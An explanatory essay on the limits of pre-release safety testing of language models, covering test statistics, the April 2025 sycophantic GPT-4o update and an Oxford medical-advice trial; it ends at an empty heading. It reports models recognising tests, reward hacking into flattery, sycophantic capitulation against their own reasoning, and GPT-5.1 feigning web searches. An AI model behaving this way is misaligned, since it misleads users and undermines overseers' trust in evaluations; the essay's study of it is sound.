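# Weak safety testing before language models are released: harmful advice, weapons uplift and business failure

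## What testing before release is meant to catch

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to answer whatever a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their abilities come from training and are not programmed one by one, so developers learn what a model can do mostly by testing it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) add in *Declare and Justify* that even testing sometimes fails to reveal what a model can do.

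A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before release that should inform the decision to release it. The developer usually publishes the results and its reasons for releasing the model in a report called a system card. A missed harm occurs when a released model does harm after the tests raised no alarm, or after somebody overruled an alarm.

Three kinds of harm require very different testing. A model can give bad advice to people who rely on it. It can help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon. When it works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as email or a payment account, its small errors can add up until a business fails.

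| Harm | Who gets hurt | How often it can arise | How severe it is | How soon it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | The user, sometimes people close to the user | In any ordinary conversation, so potentially many times a day | From trivial to fatal, one person at a time | Often late, because the user may never learn that the advice was wrong |
| Help towards a weapon | Strangers, possibly in large numbers | Very rarely, since it takes a user with the intent and the means | Catastrophic | Possibly only when an attack happens |
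| Business failure by an agent | The owner, then customers and suppliers | At every step of a long task | Mostly financial, and each single error is small | After weeks or months, in the accounts |

These are broad judgments, and every row has exceptions. Still, a large enough sample of ordinary conversations should turn up bad advice, but it will include few people who want to poison someone. A test that stops after one reply cannot show whether a model would bankrupt a business.

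### The steps of an evaluation

Suppose a developer worries that its new model will tell people that two medicines are safe together when they are not. Deciding which harms to test for is already a choice, and here nobody has listed wrong doses, which the model might also give. The developer then needs a proxy test, a safe and measurable task that stands in for a dangerous or rare one. Here the test might be 500 written questions about pairs of medicines, with answers that a pharmacist has checked.

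Next the evaluator puts the questions to the model and decides how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. When testing for weapons risks, the evaluator wants that best performance because the worry is what a determined person could extract. The medicine questions are meant to show what a tired parent would get on the first try, so an expert's careful prompting would make the model look safer than it is.

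A pharmacist, or more often a second model, scores the answers. The evaluator compares the score with a limit, such as one dangerous answer in 100. For dangerous abilities, the limit is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has decided in advance to require stronger protections. Someone then decides whether to release the model, hold it back, restrict who gets it, or add safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a capable model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals or filters on its inputs and outputs. In practice the steps repeat. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again.

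Developers rarely spell out the inference behind these tests. Barnett and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, say everyone assumes that if evaluators cannot get a model to do well on the proxy task, it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to release. That holds only if the evaluators thought of every relevant threat, the dangerous ability requires being able to do the proxy task, and the evaluators got the model's full ability out of it. The researchers think developers cannot currently justify many such assumptions, and they want regulators to halt development where the justification is missing. Most people who run these tests would not go nearly that far, but one can agree that the tests depend on these assumptions without supporting that policy.

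### The kinds of test

Question sets, or benchmarks, are the cheapest kind of test. Each has a fixed list of prompts and a rule for scoring the replies. Many are single-turn tests, which score one reply to one message, while multi-turn tests score a whole conversation.

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model behave harmfully, to find its weaknesses before others do. Safeguard tests check whether the model's refusals and filters hold, not what it can do with them switched off.

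An uplift trial compares two groups of people doing the same task. One group uses the model, and the other uses only the means they would have had anyway, such as a search engine. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. Such trials cost far more than testing a model with a list of prompts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a paper from April 2026, describes evaluations with representative numbers of human participants as uncommon outside basic red-teaming.

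The developer can also give the new version to a small share of its users and track how they rate it and whether they come back. This test comes closest to real use, but it is technically already a release, and the people in the trial are exposed to any harm the model causes. Evaluators can test agents in long simulations, in which the model runs something like a shop for weeks or months of simulated time, and then check the outcome.

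### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in a share p of conversations. Suppose also that the test conversations resemble real ones and are independent of each other. One test then comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that n tests turn up at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1 in 10,000 and n = 1,000 this comes to about 9.5%. So roughly nine times in ten the evaluator sees a perfect score, from a model that will go on to fail about 100 times in every million conversations. (The figures here are illustrations and describe no real model.)

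The same formula gives an upper bound on p after n clean tests. By convention, the bound is the largest p at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a thousand clean tests the upper bound is about 0.3%, so a million similar conversations could still include up to about 3,000 failures, or none. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when failures are rare, raising the lower bound above zero takes an exceedingly large sample.

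Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does these calculations for test set sizes that people use. AdvBench, among the most cited public sets of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites in the comparison has 2,100. The middle columns of the table below give the chance that a test set of each size produces no failures.

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests | Tests needed to push that chance below 5% |
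|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

Kaur works for a security firm's research lab and the paper is a preprint, but the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and readers can check it with a calculator.

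Kaur argues that small safety tests have some value, despite the results in the lower rows of the table. The top row shows that 520 clean prompts are strong evidence that a model does not have a problem that would turn up once in 100 conversations. Small tests are less useful for comparing rarer failure rates. A model that fails once in 1,000 times produces a clean run of 520 about 77% as often as one that fails once in 2,000, so a clean run barely distinguishes them. A single reproduced failure does settle whether a model can do the dangerous thing at all, which no number of clean runs can do.

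Test prompts are also less independent than the formula requires. Prompt writers work from templates, and 25 rewordings of one request do not amount to 25 separate tests. The standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A thousand prompts are then worth about 294 independent ones, and the bound rises from 3,000 failures per million to about 10,000. Kaur treats this as only a rough guide, though correlation within families certainly raises the bound.

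For agents, the formula applies within a single run. If an agent running a simulated business makes a costly mistake at one step in 1,000, the chance of at least one such mistake in 2,000 steps is about 86%. An error rate that would be excellent on a question set therefore makes a costly mistake likely over a task that long, though a good agent might notice and repair it.

Whether a rare failure matters depends on how many people use the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that handle billions of queries a day. At that volume, a failure too rare for evaluators to reasonably expect to see in testing happens every day.

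Even far larger test runs can miss very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a cheap way to run many more tests: take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last reply, and have the unreleased model write a new one. OpenAI's studies of this method used about 1.3 million conversations. The company still does not expect to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and says that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a run of a million. The formula gives a 9.5% chance of catching such a failure, the same as in the opening example, because the chance depends on p times n, which is the same in both cases.

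### Whether the test resembles real use

All of these calculations assume that test conversations are like real ones. Without that assumption, a clean result gives no information about how the model will behave after release, however large n is. Kaur shows algebraically that a model that fails only in a kind of conversation the test never includes will always pass, even if such conversations make up nearly all of real use.

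Safety test prompts differ measurably from what ordinary users type. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Because those queries came from ordinary users, the finding does not show that the tests are unlike what an attacker would type, but it gives some reason to doubt how well they cover the advice ordinary people get. A log of past conversations does not remove this problem, because later messages depend on the model's replies, the app's design and what users choose to do next. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that any claim about probability has to rest on a substantive assumption linking the test data to those future exchanges.

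The most direct evidence comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), by the OpenAI team behind the replay method. The team took the kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by half or more from one release to the next, and checked which tests had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Replaying ordinary conversations was right 92% of the time. However, the older tests are meant to put a model under stress, and they can do that well even if they predict poorly.

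The replay method can also be wrong. In one category it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Across all 20 categories, it did no better on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It did better than that assumption where something had changed between the two models, which is where a forecast is most useful.

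Test results can also mislead because models can often tell a test from a real conversation. Williams and colleagues had a copy of GPT-5.2 read transcripts and say which were tests. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A model that can spot a test when asked may not behave differently in one. But if it does behave better when it detects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves with users.

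Outside evaluators concede much of this. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said "It's a mess", because researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and evaluations become less accurate as they move from a model to a system to several agents together. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another nonprofit, said that whether today's evaluations are sufficient depends on how powerful the model is, what people use it for and who gets access. The short deadlines evaluators work to are a separate grievance, which none of the three was discussing.

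Stosz and Mallen both see some value in the work. Stosz counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety. Mallen pointed to a finding he considers fairly strong, that current models do not cheat at tasks to further some long-term goal. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with advice from more than 100 experts, is more pessimistic about the trend. It lists the growing difficulty of reliable testing before release among the main developments of the past year, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

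### Four points at which testing can fail

A harm can get past testing before release because nobody tested for it, the test measured it badly, somebody misread the result, or somebody overruled the result.

Dangers that nobody tests for are the hardest to guard against, because a list of dangers includes only those someone has thought of. In a mild example that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. This was a new kind of deception with no test of its own, and Williams and colleagues found only in retrospect that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. Discovering such a gap after release would be far more serious if the model had helped someone build a weapon. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat this as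 a permanent limit, since an attacker may find a route that no evaluator considered.

A safety test can mismeasure a model in several ways. The sample may be too small or too unlike real use. The proxy may track the wrong thing, so that a model passes an exam on medicines but still confuses the person asking about them. Or the evaluators may not try hard enough. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws in one security test, and 71% after other researchers gave it better tools. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) sets out three criteria for judging a test: whether it measures the intended property, whether its setting approximates real use, and what claims the result can support. A test can meet either of the first two without meeting the other.

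A sound measurement can still lead someone to a wrong conclusion. If 520 prompts produce no harmful reply, testers can defensibly claim that the failure rate on prompts like these is probably below about one in 174. "We observed no harmful outputs" is also true, but most readers will take it to mean that there are none. A model's success at a task proves that it has the ability, but failure is only weak evidence that it lacks it. People who deploy agents tend to treat a high score as a sign of readiness, yet *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) found evaluations in which capable performance masked unacceptable risks. With uplift trials, it is easy to generalize too far, from one trial to AI as a whole. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single study as evidence about one specific configuration,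 which in practice means one version of a model with one group of people on one set of tasks.

A company can find a problem in testing, understand it, and release the model anyway, without necessarily acting in bad faith. Delay costs money, and Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Some alarms are also false, so a company that stopped for every one would never release anything. How much evidence of safety to demand depends on how one weighs an unsafe release against a needless delay. Kaur works through the case of a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad. That regulator should ask for 915 clean tests if the harm in question occurs once in 100 conversations, and for 92,097 if it occurs once in 10,000. Kaur would have developers publish such a rule before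 anyone sees the test results. A company could still break its rule, but the public would be able to see that it had.

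## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, even though some of its own testers had felt that something was wrong with the update. It made the model, which had launched in May 2024, much more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with and flatter users even when doing so was untruthful or against the users' interests.

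The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release. It describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

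OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, to reduce the damage, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every conversation. On Monday they started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation.

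### How approval entered the training

A reward signal is a score that a reply receives during training. The developer has the model write replies to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

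The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the company believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A user writes that she will quit her job tomorrow to sell candles, with no savings. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval carries a tenth of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering reply wins whenever approval carries more than a third of the weight, and then, although nobody at the company asked for it, training pushes the model towards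 flattery.

Approval is a poor guide to the quality of advice, mainly because people rate a reply seconds after reading it, while the candle seller will not know for months whether the advice was good. OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* classes the episode as reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well on a measure without achieving what the measure was meant to track.

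People also dislike some kinds of flattery more than others. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), 877 participants read conversations with chatbots and rated the chatbot. They tended to rate obsequious chatbots unfavourably and excited ones favourably, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. Training on approval data might well remove the grovelling but still reward an excited reply to a terrible plan.

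The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may not have been the only cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company's early assessment was that the changes together made the model too flattering. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this, so catching it depended on testing the finished model.

### What each release check could detect

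OpenAI lists the checks in its release process, two of which apply only to some launches.

| Check | What it could detect | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of prompts) | Changes in maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks by expert testers, or "vibe checks" | Odd behaviour for which nobody had written a test | Some testers felt the model was slightly off |
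| Safety evaluations | Help for malicious users, and bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no alarm |
| Frontier risk tests, for potentially frontier models | Abilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with bioweapons | OpenAI gives no result |
| Red-teaming, for frontier models and risky new products | Weaknesses that appear when people try to cause harm | OpenAI gives no result |
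| A/B trial with a small number of users | Whether people like the new version and how they use it | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, and the April model was harming ordinary users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch. Its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

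This danger was foreseeable. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, already ruled out sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH won the A/B trial because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day. Then the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and said that it felt off, because it prolonged conversations too much and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had to weigh some testers' impressions against good test results. It released the update, and a week later called that "the wrong call".

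OpenAI and three of its employees give different accounts of how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more worried about tone and style. The employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, people at the company had correctly identified the problem before launch and lacked only a measurement to support their concern. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

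The programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote on the day of OpenAI's post that the biggest miss was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). That seems right about this launch, but as a general rule it would block good updates that testers happened to dislike. OpenAI could instead have written a few hundred messages in which users propose bad plans and compared the replies from the old version and HH. The flattery was common enough for users to notice within a weekend, so even a small test would probably have found it.

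### How an A/B trial can hide harm

An A/B trial, which gives two groups of users different versions and compares the results, is good evidence of what the average user prefers. But the average can improve while a small group gets worse advice.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each group has 10,000 users, 200 of whom are vulnerable, perhaps because they are in the early stages of a manic episode. Each user rates one reply. The new version is warmer and agrees with users more.

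| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among the 9,800 other users | 6,860 (70%) | 7,350 (75%) |
| Approval among the 200 vulnerable users | 140 (70%) | 160 (80%) |
| Approval overall | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| Vulnerable users who get dangerous advice | 4 (2%) | 12 (6%) |

Dangerous advice has tripled, and approval has risen most among the people it endangers. Anyone who looks only at overall approval will release the new version. Even if eight of those who got dangerous advice complained by switching from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, overall approval would still be 75.0%.

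Counting the dangerous replies directly would help, but less than one might expect. If the old version gave 4 and the new one 12, the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because two equally dangerous versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time by chance. Yet if the same rates held among 500 million users, the number of vulnerable people getting dangerous advice would rise from 200,000 to 600,000.

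The actual group at risk may be far smaller than 2%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. At that rate, a trial group of 10,000 would include seven such people. Psychiatric professionals who spoke to the two reporters thought the company might be understating the risk.

A better trial would measure harm separately, include enough conversations on risky subjects to compare the versions, and follow up some weeks later. But a larger trial puts more vulnerable people at risk, so simulated users are more defensible for testing the worst cases.

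### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its May 2025 post OpenAI said it would:

- treat problems of behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- let volunteers try some versions in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision;
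- improve its offline tests and A/B trials, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates, and explain the known limitations of incremental ones.

The earlier post also promised to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight in the use of feedback.

There is good evidence that OpenAI started measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same scorer graded the test, part of the improvement could come from the model learning which answers that scorer rates well.

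The results from real traffic are more persuasive. In early A/B tests, OpenAI took a random sample of replies and found that sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The April trial had lacked this kind of measurement. In October 2025 the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and created new test sets, including one for emotional reliance, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

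It is harder to tell whether a bad result on behaviour will now stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that ChatGPT received in August 2026, has no entry for sycophancy in its table of contents, although the company may still test for it privately. The card does cover conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which an adversarial simulated user responds to what the model writes. On self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced, a drop that OpenAI calls statistically significant. OpenAI launched the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in its online experiments, and it promised to investigate why the two results differed.

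OpenAI again gave reassuring results from live users more weight than a warning from another kind of test. Unlike in April 2025, it was looking for bad replies in the live data and not only for approval, and it published the conflict. The simulated conversations are deliberately hard, so the 9.9% failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, and the new model still did better than the version from May 2026, which scored 85.2%. But the online experiments may have been too small to show harm to a few users, and OpenAI's discussion of the conflict does not give the number of relevant conversations. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported better results than GPT-5.6 Sol's on all three subjects.

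Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal in good faith and still end up favouring a version that brings users back by flattering them.

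### Measuring sycophancy in 2026

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several behaviours, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three measures: how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, how often it repeats the user's political or philosophical opinions, and how far it protects the user's self-image in a moral dilemma. The April update would probably have shown up most clearly on the third measure.

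Conversation length matters a great deal. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had one language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argues with a second model for up to 25 turns. The simulated user must bring a new argument each time and can choose from 24 tactics, such as appeals to emotion. The test used 100 questions that rest on a false fact and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 4. A score of 4 means the model holds the correct position and explicitly rejects the false one. A score of 0 counts as a collapse, in which the model states the user's false claim as a general truth, without conditions.

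| Model | False fact, collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype, collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

A test that stopped after five turns would have given GPT-5.6 Terra a perfect score on stereotypes. In one run, DeepSeek's model correctly explained that traffic lights detect the metal in cars, then agreed at turn 12 that the lights weigh the cars, even though it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie. Among models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed cases where the model gave in, so ignorance explains few of those.

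These results come from pressure that few real users would keep up, so they do not estimate how often ChatGPT or Claude misleads people. In the false-fact columns, 2% to 8% of questions count as collapses because the model never gave the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was both a tested model and the judge, which may have affected its score. A human checker agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled replies.

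Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in ordinary use. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position and kept its praise in proportion. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, twice the rate when they didn't.

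Anthropic then wrote training scenarios based on the situations that had caused trouble, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. To test this, it gave the new model parts of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, and graded how it continued them. The test is demanding, but it may overstate a newer model's improvement because the conversations were chosen for older models' failures. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data. It also used one of its own models to do the grading, and checked only a small subset of the grades by hand.

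### Whether fast correction is enough

OpenAI noticed the fault over a weekend and withdrew the update within days. It concludes that its tests will never catch everything, that real use helps it find subtle problems, and that it should keep fixing them quickly. Willison compared OpenAI's post to a good report on a service outage, for which quick repair is usually the right standard. OpenAI's view has considerable merit, because some failures are too rare for any practical test to find, and a company that runs the model on its own computers can replace it for everyone in about a day.

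But the April flattery was common, and a simple test would probably have found it. Rare failures are a good reason to be able to roll back an update quickly, but they don't excuse releasing a model with a fault like this one.

Quick correction also depends on somebody complaining. Vocal users hated HH and complained at once, but the people most at risk from a flattering chatbot may enjoy it, and their enthusiasm looks like success in the data. In March 2025, before HH existed, OpenAI's leaders were getting emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

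The rollback ended the obvious sycophancy after less than a week, but a milder form lasted more than four months, until OpenAI released a less validating default model, GPT-5, in August. OpenAI had rolled back to a version from late March, called GG, which it described as more balanced. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG for its gains in maths, science and coding.

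A rollback also cannot undo permanent harm. If bad advice that weekend had led one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users to do something irreversible, 500 people would have been affected. That rate is invented, and nobody has published a real one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, and families have since sued. Those cases are not tied to the April update, and they do not prove that the conversations caused the crises. But they show that lives can be at stake in personal conversations, so OpenAI needed a test for this behaviour before release as well as a quick way to undo it.

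## Medical advice that fails once real people ask for it

Testers can find sycophancy by reading enough of a model's replies, but the replies alone don't reveal some failures of medical advice. Even if the model can give the right answer, the person asking may leave out an important symptom or misread the reply.

Strong models now do very well on medical exams. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.86% of 1,273 exam questions correctly. But an exam question sets out the relevant facts in a doctor's words and lists the possible answers. People at home start with a symptom, and many want to know whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of the advice models give patients, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information in the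 past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested what happens when ordinary people ask language models for medical advice. Each of the 1,298 UK adults in the trial read one or two of ten short medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes two of the scenarios, one about a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out with friends and one about a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted.

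Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels were self-care at home, two kinds of GP appointment, a trip to accident and emergency, and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions they had considered. Naming at least one condition on the four doctors' list counted as correct.

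Three groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024. They also tested the models on the same scenarios without human participants.

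| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names a relevant condition afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

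The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, though this still implies that fewer than half of the control group named one. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

The trial found no significant difference between the groups in choosing the right level of care. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. With 600 responses per group, the trial would probably have missed a real difference of five percentage points, so chatbots may have helped or hurt a little. The models also did poorly on this question on their own, averaging 56.3%. Testing the models alone would therefore have revealed much of this weakness, but not the trouble with naming conditions, because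 the models alone were right about 95% of the time on that task.

An outside expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* called the comparison between people using the models and the models alone somewhat misleading, because people experienced with language models had probably written the prompts for the models alone. That is a reasonable objection to the size of the gap, but it doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, because both groups were ordinary people.

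### Where the right answer got lost

Some of the loss happened before the model gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the user's opening message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Others asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully reply. One user seems to have held back details on purpose, to check the chatbot's suggestions against them.

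The models made mistakes of their own. Two started with a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. One gave a British participant part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

Two people with the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a life-threatening bleed around the brain), got opposite advice, according to the Reuters story in Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026). One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly sent them to hospital. The other described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and was told to lie down in a darkened room.

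Many users did not name a relevant condition even when the model had mentioned one. The models mentioned one in roughly 70% of conversations, but under 34.5% of users named one at the end, so about half of the users who received a correct suggestion left it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One user explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

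Much of this is not the users' fault, because patients don't know which symptoms matter. That is why doctors interview them. If a model relies on users to volunteer a symptom such as a stiff neck, some will leave it out, and developers can reduce this problem.

### How well cheaper tests predicted the trial

Developers would much rather run a question set than recruit 1,298 people, so Bean and colleagues checked whether a question set would have predicted their participants' results. They used 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Across scenarios, the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. Some of that may be noise, since only six of the questions were about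 tinnitus and ten about subarachnoid haemorrhage. Even so, the exam questions would have been a poor guide to how well people did when using the models.

The team also tested conversations with simulated patients. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, who had to describe the symptoms in everyday language and consult each of the three models. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, almost the same as the models alone. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

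The simulated patients were also much too alike. In 26 of the 30 pairings of a model with a scenario, either all ten simulated patients got the level of care right or all ten got it wrong. They also didn't show which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than on another, real users did only about two to three points better at choosing the level of care, and no better at naming conditions. These estimates are rough because they rest on ten scenarios per model. A better simulator might come closer, but one that has never been compared with real users could easily be this far off.

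### Grading the reply

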